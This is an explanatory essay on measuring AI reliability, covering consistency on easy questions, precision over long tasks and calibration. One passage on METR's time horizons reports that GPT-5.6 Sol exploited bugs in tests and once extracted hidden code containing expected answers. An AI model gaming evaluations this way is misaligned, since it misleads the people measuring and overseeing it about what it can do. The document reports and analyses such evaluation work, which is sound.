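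Text contains a lot of common-sense knowledge, even about physical things. *PIQA*, a 2019 test by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, had questions about everyday tasks, such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick if you have no brush. People got 95% right and the best models of the time got 77%. A model can learn the answer from written beauty advice, without any experience of eyeshadow or toothpicks. The same model might be unable to tell whether someone in a photograph is holding a cotton swab or a toothpick.

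The score also doesn't show how consistently GPT-4 would answer. An examiner can give full marks after a handful of good answers, and a model that gets one answer in 50 wrong will usually make no mistakes in a handful.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, a test of this kind of consistency. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions for experts. Google says in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that most benchmarks measure the hardest things models can do, while this one measures whether they can do simple things every time.

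The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family starts with one question, and the other three change its wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Most questions come with an image. For one of them, the model has to look at a neon sign and name the colour of every word's third letter. For another, it has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that aren't steaming.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, the technical report, use several measures of success. Suppose a model answers some question correctly 90% of the time, and its attempts are independent:

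- Its **pass@1**, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 90%.
- Its **pass@4**, the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, is 99.99%.
- Its **pass^4**, the chance that all four are right, is only 66%.

A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the one that works may care most about pass@4, but someone who needs a system to read medicine labels should care about pass^4.

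Under the exam's main score, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions of the question correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers. This is a stricter form of the scoring that Elazar and colleagues proposed for Winograd pairs. The variants help identify models that have learned one question but not the idea behind it, and repeating the attempts makes a lucky pass less likely.

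Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once, but they averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. The table shows the individual scores reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Company | Family pass^4 |
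|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | | 18.6% |

The Italian site LSDI (2026) cautions that a company's own benchmark is not an independent evaluation. Google sensibly keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private to stop developers training on them, but outsiders have to trust Google not to train on them either. The benchmark ranked an OpenAI model first, which counts in its favour, and Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that none of Google's own models was at the top.

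Sampling error also matters because the exam has only 136 families. Kelly and colleagues estimated it by drawing random sets of families from the exam 10,000 times and recalculating the scores each time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). By a rough calculation, a score of 92.4% on 136 families is uncertain by four or five points in either direction. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is too large to be chance, but a lead of two or three points would be weak evidence that one model is better.

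### What a score of 92.4% means

The obvious way to interpret Astra's score is to calculate how reliable each attempt would have to be. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of being right, the chance of 16 right answers in a row is p¹⁶. Setting p¹⁶ to 0.924 gives a p of about 99.5%.

But Astra was right on only 97.8% of single attempts, according to Faisal. If those attempts had been independent, its family score would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual score was much higher, so the attempts can't have been independent.

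Some questions are harder for a model than others, so two models with the same accuracy on single attempts can differ in pass^4, the share of questions a model gets right four times in a row. For example, a model with a 2% chance of error on every question gets 98% of single attempts right, but its pass^4 is only 92%. A model that always gets the same two out of 100 questions wrong and the rest right has the same single-attempt accuracy, but its pass^4 is 98%.

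Astra looks much more like the second model. Faisal reports that the examiners collected six answers to every prompt, so Astra gave 3,264 answers, of which about 72 were wrong. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six answers is to calculate how often four of them, picked at random, would all be right. If one of the six is wrong, a random four will avoid it only a third of the time. A family with even one wrong answer therefore loses at least two-thirds of its credit. (Partial credit also explains why 92.4% of 136 isn't a whole number of families.)

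Astra lost 7.6% of the available credit, the equivalent of about 10.3 families. Each family with a mistake lost between two-thirds and all of its credit, so Astra's mistakes must have come from between 11 and 15 families. In those families, it got at least a fifth of its answers wrong. In each of the other 121 or more, all 24 of its answers were correct.

If Astra's mistakes were random, a user could ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which would reduce the error rate from 2.2% to about 0.14%. Asking again helps much less when a model tends to get the same questions wrong, but a developer who knows which kinds of question cause trouble can give those to a person or a different program. Multiplying out the 97.8% accuracy would also not reliably predict how errors accumulate over a long task, because the errors are clustered.

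### How much of the exam is common sense

Humanity's First Exam mainly tests whether models can see properly and follow simple instructions. Only four of the 136 families are labelled "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning", which covers basic physics, gravity and the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight. Two more test cause and effect. A model could fail all four common-sense families and still score 97%, more than Astra did.

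Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Such errors, like counting five mugs when there are four, don't come from a lack of knowledge about the objects. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%.

A system that can't count mugs is no use in a kitchen, whatever it knows, which is a good reason to include perception in a definition of AGI. It is also a reason to report perception separately, because a forecaster who used the overall score as a threshold for "reliable common sense" would mostly be forecasting progress in vision.

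How Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also affects what the score means. They started from popular posts on X and Reddit about silly mistakes by AI models, sorted the mistakes into categories and wrote new questions for each. Between May and June 2026 they tried each question four times on five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would be shocking.

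So the exam consists of questions that were difficult for recent models, and a model's error rate on it is probably much higher than on the simple questions people ask every day. The choice of models may also have affected the ranking. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, Google's and Anthropic's models were at a disadvantage, because the examiners had twice as many chances to find their weak points.

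Google says that leading models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release, and it has invited the public to submit new questions that models still get wrong. These will keep the exam difficult, but scores on this year's and next year's versions may not be comparable, so a forecaster would have to specify the version.

### Trick questions catch people too

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built the ark. They answer the question they expected to hear. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the early 1980s, and they don't treat it as evidence that people lack general intelligence. Questions with false premises were one of the five areas that Kelly and colleagues started from. If most adults fail such a question, it would be unfair to count a model's failure on it as a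 lack of common sense.

The fair comparison is with people who answer the same questions. Faisal reports that four people tried each family's original question, and that the exam includes only questions at least three of them got right. On average, they answered 90.8% correctly on a single attempt. If that figure covers the final set, about 50 of the 136 questions had one wrong answer among the four.

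Astra's 97.8% on single attempts is higher than the human average, even though the examiners chose the questions to be easy for people and hard for machines. Headlines about AI failing the easiest questions don't mention that people failed them more often. The comparison isn't exact, because the human figure covers only the original questions and Astra's covers all the variants. Four raters are also too few to represent adults, and some of their mistakes may have come from boredom or ambiguous pictures.

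The 92.4% can't be compared in the same way, because the human figure is for one attempt at one question. If people made mistakes independently at that rate, they would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Their real score would be higher, because people's mistakes cluster as well. Someone who has worked out how to read the neon sign will probably read the next one correctly.

People and models may also fail for different reasons. Someone who fell for the question about Moses would usually notice the mistake if asked to think again. Kelly and colleagues found that extra time to reason helped models considerably on text and symbols, but far less on images. The improvement on text and symbols suggests that some of those errors are similar slips. With images, a person who miscounts four mugs can look again and recount them, but a model that perceives the image wrongly may reason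 for longer without correcting the error.

A fair threshold for reliable common sense would be the typical score of adults who answered the same families of questions several times each, rather than 100%, which few adults, if any, would achieve. Burnell, one of the exam's authors, has already proposed human testing of this kind. The threshold should use only the questions about objects, people and events, and the exam would need many more than six families of those.

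## Precision on long logical tasks

Someone who understands long division can divide a 50-digit number as well as a five-digit one, given enough time. The rule is the same at every step, so a mistake in the longer problem is usually a slip. People propose precision as a test for AGI because a system that has learned a rule should be able to keep applying it, and one that goes wrong when the problem gets longer may only have been imitating short examples. Repeated attempts at simple questions test something slightly different, because a mistake in one answer doesn't affect the others, while a slip in a long calculation can spoil every later step.

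Hendrycks and colleagues test logical deduction only briefly. In their sample question, David knows Mr Zhang's friend Jack, and Jack knows David's friend Ms Lin. Everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms Lin is from Shanghai. David is the only person who must both have a master's degree and be from Shanghai, since he knows Jack and Ms Lin. Deduction is worth 2 points out of 100, and GPT-4 scored 0 while GPT-5 scored 2. But the question takes only a few steps, so a right answer is little evidence that a system could complete a task that takes 1,000 steps.

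### How small errors add up

If a system gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. Small differences in p become large differences in the result:

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

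Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, used similar reasoning in a 2023 talk, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long. Progress may therefore seem to slow on short tests while it continues on long ones.

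The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, so the hundredth step is no harder than the first and an early mistake doesn't make later ones more likely. It also assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. Both assumptions are often false, and much of the dispute about precision is over how inaccurate they are.

### Old problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested the idea on short problems first. They turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filled in new names and numbers. A pupil who can work out the price of six pens can also work out the price of nine. Most models did worse with the new numbers, although the strongest did only slightly worse.

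Irrelevant details lowered scores more, by up to 65%. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but some models subtracted the five. Such details might also confuse a schoolchild. The models are now two years old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a set of disks, stacked on one peg from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. The same simple routine works for any number of disks, which makes the puzzle a convenient test of whether a system can keep following a rule as the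 number of moves grows.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but from about eight disks the models' accuracy collapsed towards zero.

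The paper became famous partly for two further results. First, as the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Second, the models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution routine. The second result matters more for precision because the models had only to follow the routine and didn't need to find it themselves.

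Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

- A list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so the solution for 13 disks or more would not fit in 64,000 tokens. One model had stopped partway and explained that it wanted to avoid a long answer.
- In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the models lost marks for not finding one.
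- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

The objection about River Crossing is right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the main result, since the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. That would explain missing moves but not illegal ones, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40.

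The programs show that the models could state the routine, which appears in many programming textbooks, but not that they could carry it out. Lawsen also admits running too few trials for a firm result.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests on both puzzles and found some support for each side. Models could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when the puzzle was solvable, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The large River Crossing puzzles need a bigger boat, which makes them a different problem, so solving them doesn't cancel the failures that Shojaee and colleagues found with only three pairs.

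The Tower of Hanoi results also don't fit the formula pⁿ with a fixed p. If half of a model's attempts have gone wrong by move 40, it should fail a 31-move puzzle about 42% of the time, but Claude was nearly perfect at that length. Claude also got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move apparently depended on the size of the whole puzzle, although every move follows the same rule.

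This is good evidence that the models of early 2025 didn't apply the rule as a careful person would, but weaker evidence that they couldn't reason. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a version of the puzzle with ten disks in which shuffled labels made memorised solutions useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer, following the curve one would expect if small random errors were building up. Someone copying out 255 moves by hand might also lose their place without forgetting how the puzzle works.

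### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a test in which almost the only way to fail is to lose one's place. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number, such as 37 or −12. In every turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. They supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the models only had to carry out the plan.

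Nearly all the models in the first tests were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a correct record less than half the time. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each step, its record would still have been correct 86% of the time after 15 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Models got turn 100 wrong more often when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Larger models handled long records better, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate. Errors are therefore not independent, as had been assumed, because one mistake makes the next more likely. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering.

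Reasoning also allowed much longer calculations. In a second experiment, the researchers put all the words in one request and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 steps. However, this task is easier than a puzzle in which each move depends on the last, because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups.

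### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Instead of asking for the whole solution, they split the task up:

1. Each call to the model received the solution routine, the current position and the previous move, and had to produce one move and the position that followed.
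2. The software asked for the same move several times, and discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format.
3. It accepted a move once that move was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the new position to the next call.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and that in the worst case all the wrong answers agree. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

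1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a million-move solution has about a 99.9% chance of containing no errors. If the software accepted the first answer each time, that chance would be practically zero. A much longer puzzle would need only a slightly bigger lead, and so only a few more votes per step.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. On the full puzzle, some mistakes recurred, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing away long or badly formatted answers removed many of these repeated errors. Without that filter, an incorrect move might have won the vote at one of the million steps.

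Splitting has another disadvantage, which *LEAD* (2026) calls the "no-recovery bottleneck". A call given only the current position can't detect an earlier call's mistake, so a wrong move that wins the vote stays in the solution. A person who can look back over the whole page might notice it.

Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the routine didn't help a model that had to write out the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it too, and a weaker model succeeded, apparently because it never had to keep track of more than one move. But people provided the routine and decided what counted as a step. A tax return or a legal contract doesn't come divided into a million small questions with one right answer each. The experiment shows that people can build a very precise system from an imprecise model when they already know how to do the task.

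### Newer models on long chains

By 2026, the simplest kind of long deduction was no longer very difficult for some reasoning models. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) covers problems that require following a chain of links, from A to B to C and so on. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode were wrong only about 1% of the time, even at a problem size of 144.

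Models still had trouble when the steps were harder. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on unfamiliar logic problems at depths of 15, 127 and 255. Both models' performance collapsed on the deep problems when they worked unaided, but was far more stable when they could write and run code. The test used few problems. Both companies have since released stronger models, which would probably fail only at greater depths.

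A model's accuracy per step also depends on the kind of step, so a threshold of 99.9% would have to specify which kind. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine types of puzzle and found that models lasted longest on the Tower of Hanoi and broke down earlier on problems with many interacting constraints, such as colouring a map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour.

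### METR's time horizons

Most work doesn't consist of identical moves that can be counted. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

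Roughly speaking, a two-hour horizon means that the agent can do half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may need much less time. The agents can run code, read the error messages and try again, so a mistake doesn't necessarily make them fail the task, whereas it does in the Tower of Hanoi.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed applying the compounding formula to these results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, analogous to a radioactive half-life. At an 80% success rate, t is about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon.

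The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is smaller than a constant failure rate would predict. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, the 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same suite, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

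### Why the 80% horizon is so short

One possible explanation is that agents fail mostly at the beginning of a task, and an agent that gets through the first few minutes is likely to finish. Ord came to believe this in 2026, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). But Zhao proves that the curve can't establish it, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve.

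Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate during each task. Its overall 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes and its 50% horizon about 2 hours 20 minutes, a ratio of only 0.15. The agent fails many short tasks in the harder half, which lowers the 80% horizon, but still completes most long tasks in the easier half, which keeps the 50% horizon high.

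In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao uses the repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate declines during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding four times in a row on one task is as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes should then be a quarter of the horizon for one success, and even shorter if the rate declines. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.4 times shorter, which counts against a declining rate. Zhao's own tests on METR's original suite also count against one for the five frontier models examined, but the result on the newer suite depends on how METR obtained the human times.

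The risk of failure may rise as a task goes on, or the time a person needs for a task may be a poor guide to how difficult it is for an AI agent. The existing data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include the same task at different lengths. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It describes long runs as tending to go either well or badly off course, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

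The failure of the simple model matters most at very high reliability. For Opus 4.5, a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two measured horizons, would give about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the results.

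### The newest figures

The 50% horizons have grown quickly, but METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

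Cheating has made the estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the tests, and once extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts, and METR didn't consider either figure reliable. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. In November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

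The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore among the newest a forecaster can use, and even that supports little more than "several hours or longer". It does not directly measure 99% reliability or performance on work outside software.

### How much precision to demand

People make mistakes too. A bookkeeper who enters 99.9% of figures correctly has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 entries right. Bookkeeping works because the totals have to match, and when they don't, someone looks for the mistake. If a check finds and corrects 95% of errors, a system with 99% accuracy per step has a 95% chance of finishing 100 steps correctly, compared with 37% without the check. A test that requires a perfect first attempt would therefore exclude a lot of competent human work.

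A fixed percentage is the simplest threshold to state and makes models easy to compare, but it has to specify the task length and whether it refers to steps or finished tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 earned about half of the partial credit for office-style computer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and neither completed more than 10% of those that take about two and a half hours. Newer models have done better, but the two ways of scoring would still produce different results.

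A human baseline is fairer, as it is for common sense, but takes more work. Shojaee et al. and Sinha et al. didn't give their puzzles to people, so their experiments don't show how many adults would list 255 moves without a slip. METR did test human professionals, and they often failed. Zhao cites a statistical fit to their results which implies that their 80% horizon is only about 5% of their 50% horizon, an even smaller ratio than Claude's. Some of them may have given up rather than made a mistake, but 99% success on day-long tasks would clearly be a superhuman standard.

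The third option is to require as much precision as the job does. A pharmacist's mistake can kill someone, while an editor will probably catch a mistake in a first draft. Employers should use this standard, and so should forecasters who want to know which jobs AI could take over. But it makes a poor threshold for AGI, because every job would have its own and some would be stricter than any person could meet unaided. A bank, for example, wouldn't accept a payment system that was only as accurate as a good clerk.

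The human baseline is the best of the three for a definition of AGI based on human thinking. Examiners could give adults and AI systems the same kind of problem at several lengths, allow both the same opportunity to check their work, and mark only the final answer. They should publish the success rate at each length. If adults solve 90% of the 30-step problems and 60% of the 250-step problems, a system that solves all the 30-step problems but none of the 250-step ones hasn't met the standard.

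## Calibration: whether a system knows when it is wrong

People can get by with imperfect knowledge partly because they have some idea of what they might have got wrong. A carpenter who isn't sure of a measurement, for example, takes it again before cutting the wood. An AI system that made as many mistakes as a good clerk would be much more useful if it flagged its uncertain answers, because someone could then check only those.

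A system's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain are right. Its willingness to abstain is how readily it says "I don't know". A student who predicts a mark of 40% on a hard exam and gets 40% is inaccurate but has judged the result well. Another student may know most of the answers but leave half of them blank for fear of being wrong.

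### Two ways to score confidence

To measure calibration, an examiner usually asks the system to give a percentage with each answer, and then groups together the answers with similar percentages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, c_b is the average confidence of the answers in that group, and a_b is the share of them that are right.

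The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Zero is the best possible result on both measures. Saying 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose a system answers ten quiz questions. It is 90% confident in five of its answers, and four of those are right. It is 50% confident in the other five, and two of those are right. Its confidence is ten percentage points too high in each group, so its ECE is 0.10. For the Brier score, the four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, the wrong one adds 0.81, and the five answers at 50% add 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, and dividing by ten gives 0.21.

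### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Another system might also get six of the ten questions right but say "60%" every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Similarly, a weather forecaster who announced the yearly share of rainy days every morning would be perfectly calibrated over the year, but the forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

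The Brier score can tell these systems apart because it has three components:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so despite its name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is high when a system's confident answers are right much more often than its doubtful ones. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and it doesn't depend on the stated confidence at all. (The formula is exact when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence.)

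| What the system says | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 50% for five | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% for the six right answers, 0% for the four wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The slightly overconfident system gets a better Brier score than the one that always says 60%, because its confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A low calibration error can't serve as a threshold for AGI by itself, since a system could achieve one by always stating its average accuracy. A low Brier score isn't enough either, because accuracy also lowers it. A system that is right 99% of the time and always says "99%" scores about 0.01, even though it can't identify any of its mistakes. Examiners should therefore report resolution separately.

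### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such hallucinations to two stages of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model can't work out a date that it has rarely or never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well must sometimes invent such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no mistakes.

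Good calibration doesn't prevent hallucination. A model with no information about someone's birthday might correctly give each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365, but any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. It can avoid the error by answering "I don't know", so Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable in every language model.

In the second stage, developers train the model to give better answers, and benchmarks influence what counts as better. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical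 model that admits its doubts, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to release the one that guesses.

Simple arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules, but it is harder to establish how much hallucination the rules cause. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards good answers, and less so afterwards. This fits their argument, although reinforcement learning changes many things at once. Companies competing on the same benchmarks have released models that differ greatly in how often they guess, so the grading can't be the only cause.

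### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The system should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

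The average score for an answer is positive only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the confidence target, t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) At the 75% target, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

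In the ten-question example, ordinary grading gives both imperfect systems six points if they answer everything. The one that can partly recognise its mistakes would lose two points by withholding its doubtful answers. With a 75% target, each wrong answer loses three points, so this system would give only the five answers it was 90% confident in and score 4 − 3 = 1. The system that always reports 60% confidence would answer nothing and score zero, or 6 − 12 = −6 if it ignored the instructions and answered everything. Unlike ECE, this method rewards a system for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

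An examiner can repeat the test with different targets to check whether the system becomes suitably more cautious as the penalty for mistakes rises. The system never has to state a percentage, so the method suits tasks where people want an answer or a refusal. The researchers would add these targets to the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset the incentive to guess on the other benchmarks.

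Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a separate test, *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. They instruct models to answer only when confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

Only three of the 36 models tested at the launch in November 2025 scored above zero. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, but on 81% of the others it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Those wrong answers made up about 49% of all questions, so its score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly, 36%, but guessed less often and came first with 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16% correctly but still finished ahead of GPT-5, at about −6, because it gave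 far fewer wrong answers.

A program that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but say it rarely matters in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. It would matter for an AGI threshold, because a developer could train a model to refuse more often in order to pass. The threshold would also need to require a minimum share of correct answers.

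### Overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known calibration figures. Models gave a percentage confidence with each answer to its expert-level questions. The calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The eight models in the main results, all from early 2025 or before, got between 2.7% and 13.4% of questions right and had calibration errors of 73% to 89%. GPT-4o got 2.7% right and had an error of 89%, about what it would have had by claiming 92% confidence in every answer.

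But the exam was bound to make models look overconfident, because Phan and colleagues accepted a question only after several leading models had failed it. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. If an examiner keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model will seem to be 90 percentage points overconfident. Some models in the results weren't used to select the questions, but the selection probably makes them look overconfident too, because models often make similar mistakes.

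The way the questions were selected doesn't fully excuse the systems for not knowing when they are wrong, because most people who can't answer such questions know that they can't. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew.

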